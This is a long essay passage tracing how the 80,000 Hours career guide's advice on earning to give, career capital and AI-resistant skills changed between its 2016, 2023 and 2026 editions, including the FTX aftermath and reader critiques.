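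The evidence came mostly from people running organisations, who notice unfilled posts every day, and the professors were estimating the value of an exceptional colleague, which few readers could count on being. But many readers took "talent gap" to mean that any capable person was in demand. In 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* replaced the phrase with the names of specific skills, such as machine learning research or running a small non-profit. If employers normally accept 1% to 10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will still reject most of them.

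Higher salaries do not always solve the problem. If a charity with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the raises alone cost as much as one of the old salaries, so the new employee costs about twice as much as expected. Whether money or people are scarcer also depends on the cause. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that earning to give is a very good choice for someone who puts poverty first. 80,000 Hours agreed that money was scarcer in global health than in work on global catastrophes.

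By 2019 the correction had caused a new misunderstanding. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, written by someone about to join the staff, explained that the organisation had kept repeating that effective altruism was not all about earning to give. Occasional readers who believed otherwise needed to hear this, but some regular readers, who had never believed it, concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone. The writer thought it was still best for the substantial number of people whose comparative advantage lay in earning money. The post gives no count of the readers who over-corrected, but the worry was plausible because regular readers saw the same warning many times.

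### FTX and the advice on harm

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with the stated aim of earning to give. In November 2022 FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. 80,000 Hours had held him up as a model on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. It later said that featuring him so prominently was a mistake and that it deeply regretted it. It removed most references to him and changed how it vets stories like his.

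*Which jobs help people the most?*, a chapter of the 2023 guide, discusses Sam Bankman-Fried both under earning to give and in a closing warning about power. It was written before the verdict, so it describes him as charged with fraud. 80,000 Hours writes that it felt "betrayed and shaken", and that he was wrong even if he told himself that the rewards justified the risks. The advice on harmful jobs is also stricter than in 2017. The guide now says that doing harm for the greater good is "almost never a good idea", even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm. In *The 80000 Hours Career Guide*, Todd devotes an appendix to the subject, which the 2017 printing did not have.

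The 2023 chapter's closing warning covers a risk that the 2017 advice left out. In 2017 the advice on harm was about which job to take. Todd listed founding a technology company as one of the two highest-earning paths, but he did not discuss what a founder might do to protect a fortune. The 2023 chapter points out that people with more influence face stronger temptations and hear less criticism. It advises anyone who becomes rich to promise donations publicly in advance and to appoint a board and advisers who can restrain them. For the same reason, 80,000 Hours began to count good character as career capital.

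These safeguards leave open whether to encourage people to seek great wealth. Suppose one founder in 100 gives 500 times as much as an engineer and the rest give nothing. The average founder still gives five times as much as the engineer, but all the donations depend on how one very rich person behaves. In its separate article on earning to give, 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how far to recommend seeking great wealth in order to donate. It has fewer worries about accountants, engineers and doctors who donate.

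FTX explains the new warnings better than it explains the lower standing of earning to give. The 2023 chapter treats earning to give mainly as a baseline, a good option that most readers can beat, and recommends it to about 10% of the people 80,000 Hours advises individually. The figure was already as low as 15% in 2015, though for a different group. The estimated benefit of the baseline had also fallen. In 2017 Todd estimated that an average graduate who gave a tenth of their lifetime income to the Against Malaria Foundation could save almost 100 lives. The 2023 estimate was about 40, despite a higher assumed salary.

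### More routes into policy and organisations

A February 2023 printing of the guide still listed the original four approaches (80,000 Hours, 2023). The rewritten guide has five: earning to give, communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and building organisations. This is partly relabelling, since political and policy jobs already topped Todd's list of advocacy careers. But the separate section on government and policy puts more emphasis on unglamorous official posts. Senior officials often oversee budgets of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and 80,000 Hours argues that spending such a budget a couple of per cent better is worth millions.

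The 2026 version adds figures for the United States. The federal budget is about $142 million for each of the 12,000 senior executives and political appointees. Two per cent of that is $2.8 million, more than 20 times Jeff's yearly donation. However, the calculation attributes the whole budget to these officials, who cannot redirect much of it. A dollar saved in an ordinary programme may also do far less good than a dollar given to a carefully chosen charity.

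The section on building organisations replaces the one on direct work. It warns that many charity jobs achieve little, then argues for working as a manager, fundraiser or finance worker at the charities that work well. One example is Clare Donaldson, the third employee of the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead in paint. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 chapter, almost all paint on sale in Malawi was lead-free by 2024, after the charity worked with the government there.

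In 2026, earning to give is still the first of the five approaches, and the guide now introduces it with Fred Mulder, a dealer in Picasso prints who has given away roughly £10 million. 80,000 Hours still calls it a baseline but no longer says what share of people should choose it. It recommends the path mainly to people who suit a high-earning career and no other high-impact one, or who want to support a family or fund a neglected cause. It now calls lapsing "a real risk". Donors it advised have spent more on themselves than they expected to as students, though they have kept making large donations. On harm, it reports that Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison. It admits that some cases are hard, such as that of Oskar Schindler, who ran a munitions factory for the Nazis and used the profits to save hundreds of Jews. But it says readers are probably not in his position and should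 refuse a job that seems morally wrong.

The 2026 chapter also returns to whether organisations need money or people. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations how much they would give up in donations to keep a key member of staff, they often named hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. On those figures, a key employee is worth more than the engineer's $125,000. But on its page of mistakes, 80,000 Hours warns against relying on similar answers from an earlier survey, partly because hiring and managing new people takes up so much of senior staff's time.

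Jeff left Google in 2022 for a non-profit project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. He thinks he does much more good there than he would by donating to it, because the project seems to need skilled people far more than money. He began by writing code and analysing data, but the management skills he had learned at Google turned out to be more useful, and he now leads the project.

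## Investing in yourself: from transferable skills to getting good at something useful

Few graduates can step straight into the jobs that the guide recommends, so it also advises them on what to do first. In the 2017 printing, Todd begins with Kate (a pseudonym), who joined a non-profit straight after university to make a difference. She soon hit a limit on how far she could advance and went back to the corporate sector for several years. Todd thinks she would have ended up ahead if she had started there. Leaders of effective non-profits told 80,000 Hours that people usually advance faster in companies, which train them better, and that their own organisations recruit from companies.

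Kate had too little career capital, a term Todd learned from the writer Cal Newport. In 2017 he divided it into skills, connections, credentials and runway. Credentials include reputation and achievements as well as degrees, so a programmer's published code counts. Runway is how long someone could live comfortably without an income. Todd recommended at least six months, and said 12 to 18 months makes a major career change possible.

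### The two mistakes in the 2016 book

Todd first warns against ignoring chances to invest in yourself. He cites evidence that most people do their best work in middle age. Theoretical physicists and lyric poets peak at around 30, psychologists and chemists at around 40, and historians and novelists at around 50. The average chief executive of a large American company is 55, as is the average first-term president. Research on expert performers suggests that reaching the top of an established field takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. Skills learned early are also useful for longer. Todd therefore advises young readers to lean towards career capital when it conflicts with immediate impact, unless they come across an especially urgent opportunity.

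This is good evidence that people need a long time to become excellent, but weak evidence about where they should spend that time. Chief executives tend to be older partly because promotion takes a long time. And a physicist who peaks at 30 got there by doing physics, not by picking up general skills in another job. The research on practice covers practice within one field, so if anything it supports specialising early.

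In contrast to his first warning, Todd's second is to build flexible career capital, meaning capital that is useful in many kinds of job. Almost every organisation needs marketing and management, but few need an expert on Kenyan microfinance. Tara, who trained as a pharmacist and worked with the Red Cross, decided she could do more good elsewhere and found that her specialised knowledge was no longer useful.

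He argues for flexibility mainly because the future is uncertain. Jobs appear and disappear, and he cites a 2013 estimate that about half of all jobs were at high risk of automation within twenty years. People's interests change more than they expect. The most pressing problem may change too, as when climate change overtook nuclear war in public concern. He thinks flexibility matters most when people start work, because they know least about these things then. He still thinks the best plan is to commit to one path and do well in it, provided the skills carry over to others.

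Todd's list of good first jobs starts with organisations known for high performance, with technology firms and management consultancies near the top. Rob Mather learned management and persuasion in sales and consulting before he founded the Against Malaria Foundation. Todd prefers consulting to law and banking because it is growing, leads to more kinds of job and is less likely to do harm. He also suggests programming courses, government leadership schemes, and doctorates in economics or computer science, but warns against a philosophy doctorate for anyone unsure about academia.

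### Readers in the wrong jobs

By December 2017, 80,000 Hours had found that some of its most engaged readers were aiming for consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. It thought these were rarely the best first jobs for someone focused on its top problems, and that most such people should have gone directly into one of its highest-ranked careers, or perhaps to graduate school.

80,000 Hours attributed this partly to misunderstanding. Todd had recommended consulting to people who were "really unsure", and had written that anyone with a clearer aim could probably find something better. But the organisation also admitted that it had put too much emphasis on flexibility and too little on the career capital that its top problems required. Its online quiz still rated consulting and technology entrepreneurship highly, and its ranking of careers had listed them first, so readers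 who followed that ranking had not misunderstood the advice.

The organisation also thought that, in some of its top careers, work by people who shared its aims was worth much more now than later. The yearly fall in value is called the discount rate. In an invented example, work is worth 20% less for each year it is delayed. After two years it is worth 64% as much (0.8 × 0.8), so two years of preparation must raise a person's output by about 56% to break even. If two years on the job would have made the person 20% better anyway, the preparation must raise output by about 76% over a long career.

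The conclusion depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year, two years of preparation need to raise output by only 11% to be worthwhile, and ten years need to multiply it by about 1.7. At 20%, ten years would have to multiply it by more than nine, which few people could hope for. A year later 80,000 Hours conceded that it should have been more sceptical about the discount rates in its survey of employers and relied on them less. An urgent problem is a reason to start early, but nobody had a reliable figure for how early.

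### The old chapter stays up

80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the chapter later that year. It drafted two long articles on career capital but published neither, because Todd had too little time to write. The old chapter stayed on the website. After a critic on the effective altruism forum pointed this out, the organisation put a note at the top of the page, which it said it "should have done a year earlier". It had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of about one full-time person working on articles.

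According to a reading list that Pablo (2022) edited for the forum, Todd published an article in November 2019 urging readers to look at other options before committing to consulting, and a new article on career capital in September 2021. A February 2023 printing of the 80,000 Hours book still had a section on the mistake of not building flexible career capital.

The forum critic's main complaint was that newcomers would find the old advice in the career guide, and the opposite advice only in an annual report that few of them would open. The critic also thought the reversal was a reason to distrust the new advice, and asked how anyone could choose narrow skills now to meet shortages five to ten years away when 80,000 Hours had changed its mind so much over a similar period. Someone who had made sacrifices to enter consulting would now learn that the organisation saw little value in it.

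A forum member who was about to join the staff replied that a specialist's second-best option is usually close to the best one. Someone who prepares for a government job in AI policy and finds the field crowded could move to a think tank or another area of technology policy. If a field is crowded because many people followed the advice to enter it, that is good for the world.

The critic answered with a case that the reply about AI policy doesn't cover. A person might spend years preparing to run operations at an effective altruism organisation, fail to get such a job, and end up at an ordinary business with less pay and less impact than if they had never read the advice. Crowding may well be good for the world, but the people who lose out are those who trusted the guide.

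The same critic argued that the top careers are so competitive that most readers would end up using their fallback plans, and that the site offered almost no concrete help with these. Staff pointed to the alternatives in their career reviews and to their planning tool, which asks for a less competitive Plan B and a Plan Z in case everything goes wrong. The examples of Plan Z included moving back in with parents, sleeping on a friend's sofa and working at a deli. The critic replied that many people don't have parents or friends who can help, and that the deli may not be hiring. Staff doubted that advice on getting a job at a deli was what readers most needed. They were probably right, but someone deciding whether to risk two years on a competitive career needs to know how bad failure would be.

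In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, a mathematics graduate describes what can happen without a fallback. The writer stopped trying for good grades, made little effort to learn programming, and expected to work for an effective altruism organisation. In 2018 the writer applied for about seven such roles, reached the last stage four times and received no offers. The writer was then unemployed or underemployed for more than two years before getting an entry-level job as a data analyst in the British civil service, and was promoted within the year. The writer blames the version of the advice circulating in the community more than 80,000 Hours' own text, which had said to keep options open. This is one person's account, but it shows that readers could also err by building too little flexible career capital.

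### Weighing specialist against transferable

Todd had not settled the question by September 2020, when he listed the choice between specialist and transferable career capital among the things 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong (*Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*; Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). If today's top priority still leads in twenty years, the specialist is better placed to work on it, but if a new problem has overtaken it, the person with transferable skills can switch more easily. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is, how large the advantage is in each, and how much more pressing the new problem is.

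Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist does 100 units of good a year if the priority holds and 30 if it doesn't, while a generalist does 60 either way. The specialist does more good on average if the chance that the priority holds is above 43%. If the specialist has a decent fallback, worth 50 units instead of 30, that threshold drops to 20%. A good fallback can therefore justify a specialist path even for someone who doubts that today's priorities will last. Todd said that many of the careers 80,000 Hours recommended had such a fallback.

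He also advised anyone who was unsure, or who needed both kinds of career capital, to build the transferable kind first, because they could still specialise afterwards. He was thinking less of consulting than of jobs like the civil service and journalism, where people can work on many different problems over a career. He thought 10,000 experts in varied fields would be more useful to the community as a whole than 10,000 consultants. That is plausible, because a community can absorb some failed career choices if others succeed. An individual has only one career, so the forum critic's question about fallbacks matters more to readers than to the organisation advising them.

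### The 2023 answer: skills, back-up plans and character

In the 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours replaced its advice on flexibility with "get good at something useful". It advises readers to choose a valuable skill that suits them, find work where they can practise it, and make specific back-up plans rather than rely on their skills being transferable. The organisation says its old focus could lead people to neglect the experience needed for the most impactful jobs, such as time in an AI laboratory or a course in synthetic biology. It still prefers the more transferable skill, all else being equal. It is less keen on consulting as a route to working on the most pressing problems, though it thinks consulting is best for some people.

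The new slogan is an improvement because it focuses readers on what they will be able to do, while "flexible" had encouraged them to look at employers' names. The guide now covers transferable and specialist career capital only briefly, for about one minute out of fifty in the 80,000 Hours audio version.

80,000 Hours argues that credentials and connections come more easily to people who already have something useful to offer. An earlier blog post, *The career and the community* (2019), however, attributes much of the value of a place at Harvard or in a well-known start-up programme to the signal it sends and the access it gives to people and money. Readers who keep hearing about a "skill gap" may neglect these advantages because they are harder to argue for explicitly. This objection is strongest for fields such as politics, where a capable but unknown newcomer may get no chance to show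 what they can do.

The other addition is character. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a summary of the 2023 chapter, lists it alongside skills, connections, credentials and runway. In 2017 Todd had mentioned that friends and colleagues shape a person's character, but only as a reason to choose connections carefully. Since the FTX collapse, 80,000 Hours has asked readers to consider how any job will affect their character. For example, a job at a firm where colleagues routinely mislead customers might offer excellent training, pay and contacts but still leave someone worse prepared to do good. However, jobs' effects on character are hard to compare, and people may not notice a gradual change in their own standards.

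Within a year, 80,000 Hours was correcting readers in the other direction. Its *Our new series on building skills* (2024) says that many readers had come away undervaluing career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. Like the 2017 correction, it gives no count. It also says that people often exaggerate the conflict between building career capital and having an immediate impact, since many jobs that build career capital involve direct work on an important problem. Todd had made that point in the 2016 book with the advice to "do what contributes", but he listed it last among the ways to get career capital.

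### Skills that gain value as AI improves

The 2026 online chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, still opens with Kate. The main change is the advice on which skills to learn. In 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, Todd recalls that the organisation told many people to learn to code ten years earlier. He says that this worked well for those who did, but that the case for it is now much less clear.

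He argues that AI lowers the value of the skills it has mastered and raises the value of those it hasn't, because the remaining tasks limit how much gets done. For example, after cash machines spread through the United States in the 1990s, the number of bank clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened so many more that the total number of clerks rose for two decades, then fell after online banking arrived. With cash machines, clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

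Radiologists are still in the rising phase. Todd told Qureshi that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI raises their productivity by perhaps 20% or 30%. Even if AI did all the image analysis, a radiologist could handle at most 50% more cases. Radiologist employment in the United States has risen, and they earn around $500,000 a year.

Neither example guarantees that a partly automated job will grow. If radiologists become 25% more productive and hospitals want only 10% more scans, they need fewer radiologists. Employment may also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as growing demand for scans. And AI may learn the other two-thirds of the job. Todd accepts that it is hard to predict when automation will stop raising employment and start reducing it. He cites a model by the research institute Epoch AI in which AI becomes capable of every task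 in the early 2030s, but wages still rise tenfold until around 2037 and crash to zero only when AI has taken over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely. Because the forecast depends so much on that last 1%, it is a poor basis for a forty-year plan, and Todd recommends adjusting as things change.

He suggests looking for skills that are valuable now and meet at least two of these conditions:

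- **AI finds them hard to automate**, because the work is messy, takes a long time to show results or calls for human judgement.
- **People need them to build or use AI**, as with directing AI agents, cybersecurity or building data centres.
- **They produce something people would buy much more of** if it were cheaper, such as healthcare. Tax returns fail this condition, since people only file once a year.
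- **Other people can't learn them quickly**, so the supply of workers is slow to catch up.

Todd also wants skills to be quick to learn relative to their value, and transferable in case an industry disappears. Flexibility has regained some importance, this time because of automation. Quick learning is in tension with the fourth condition, because a skill that anyone can learn in three months will not stay scarce. The two are compatible only when a skill suits someone's strengths, so that they learn it faster than most people would.

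The older forecasts are a reason to be cautious about these conditions. In 2017 Todd thought the safest jobs needed creativity, high-level problem-solving and social intelligence. AI now writes poetry that most readers can't tell from human work, and many people use it for therapy. In his chapter Todd expects AI to improve at long, open-ended tasks too, which would weaken the first condition. *How not to lose your job to AI*, an earlier 80,000 Hours article on the same theme, lists using AI to solve real problems first in its preview of valuable skills. That seems a safer choice because the skill becomes more useful as the models improve.

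80,000 Hours now favours consulting even less. In its *Which jobs best advance your career?*, Todd notes that more than half of Harvard students go into consulting, finance, law or technology, and warns that AI could easily replace junior staff who make slides. He now prefers small, growing organisations, partly because they offer better chances of promotion. In a firm with one manager for every five juniors, where managers stay nine years and juniors three, only a third of a management post opens on average during a junior's stay, so each junior has about a one in 15 chance of promotion. If the firm doubles in size every three years, Todd puts the chance at about one in three. That estimate assumes the firm keeps doubling, and he warns that many small organisations are dysfunctional.

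He also admits that the idea of career capital could have misled him. If he had known about it when he founded 80,000 Hours, he would probably have concluded that a job in investing was better preparation. He now thinks he learned more, achieved more and met more interesting people by starting the charity.

### One graduate, three editions

Imagine a mathematics graduate who is worried about AI but doesn't know whether research would suit them. They have offers from a consulting firm and a small software company, and could also apply for a doctorate in machine learning.

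The 2016 book ranks AI first among problems, but it recommends flexible career capital for someone this uncertain. Consulting, software and a doctorate in computer science all qualify. The graduate would stay involved in AI safety by going to conferences and giving away 1% to 10% of their income. Many readers in this position would have chosen consulting. A careful reader would also have followed the next chapter's advice to speak to people in the field and try out the work.

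Under the 2023 guide, the graduate would first choose a skill, perhaps machine learning or information security, and then look for a job in which to practise it. The software company would be more attractive than the consultancy, and ordinary software engineering would be a specific back-up plan if research didn't work out. Alex Lawsen, who managed 80,000 Hours' career advisers, explained in an interview with the organisation why short AI timelines don't necessarily mean working on AI right away.

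In 2026 Todd would advise the graduate to test their fit before applying for the doctorate, which takes a median of 5.7 years in the United States. He told Qureshi that people can move into work on AI risk within months by taking a short course, asking organisations what they need and completing a project to show employers. The graduate might turn out to be good at operations or communications instead, which many of these organisations need. If research suits them, they could learn to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill that meets at least two of Todd's conditions because it is hard to automate and becomes more useful as AI improves.

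Todd's example is Bilal Chughtai, who left a doctorate in cosmology after one week, took a job that improved his programming and studied machine learning on the side. After several fellowships, he joined Google DeepMind to research how AI models work internally. Todd picked him as a success story, and others who took the same route may still be looking for a job.

The software job is a reasonable choice under all three editions, but the consulting offer drops from a leading option to one of the last. In two years of consulting, the graduate would learn a lot about business but very little about whether they can do machine learning research, which they could find out from a three-month project. A graduate with six months of savings can afford to do the project first. One without savings would do better to take the software job and study on the side, as Chughtai did.
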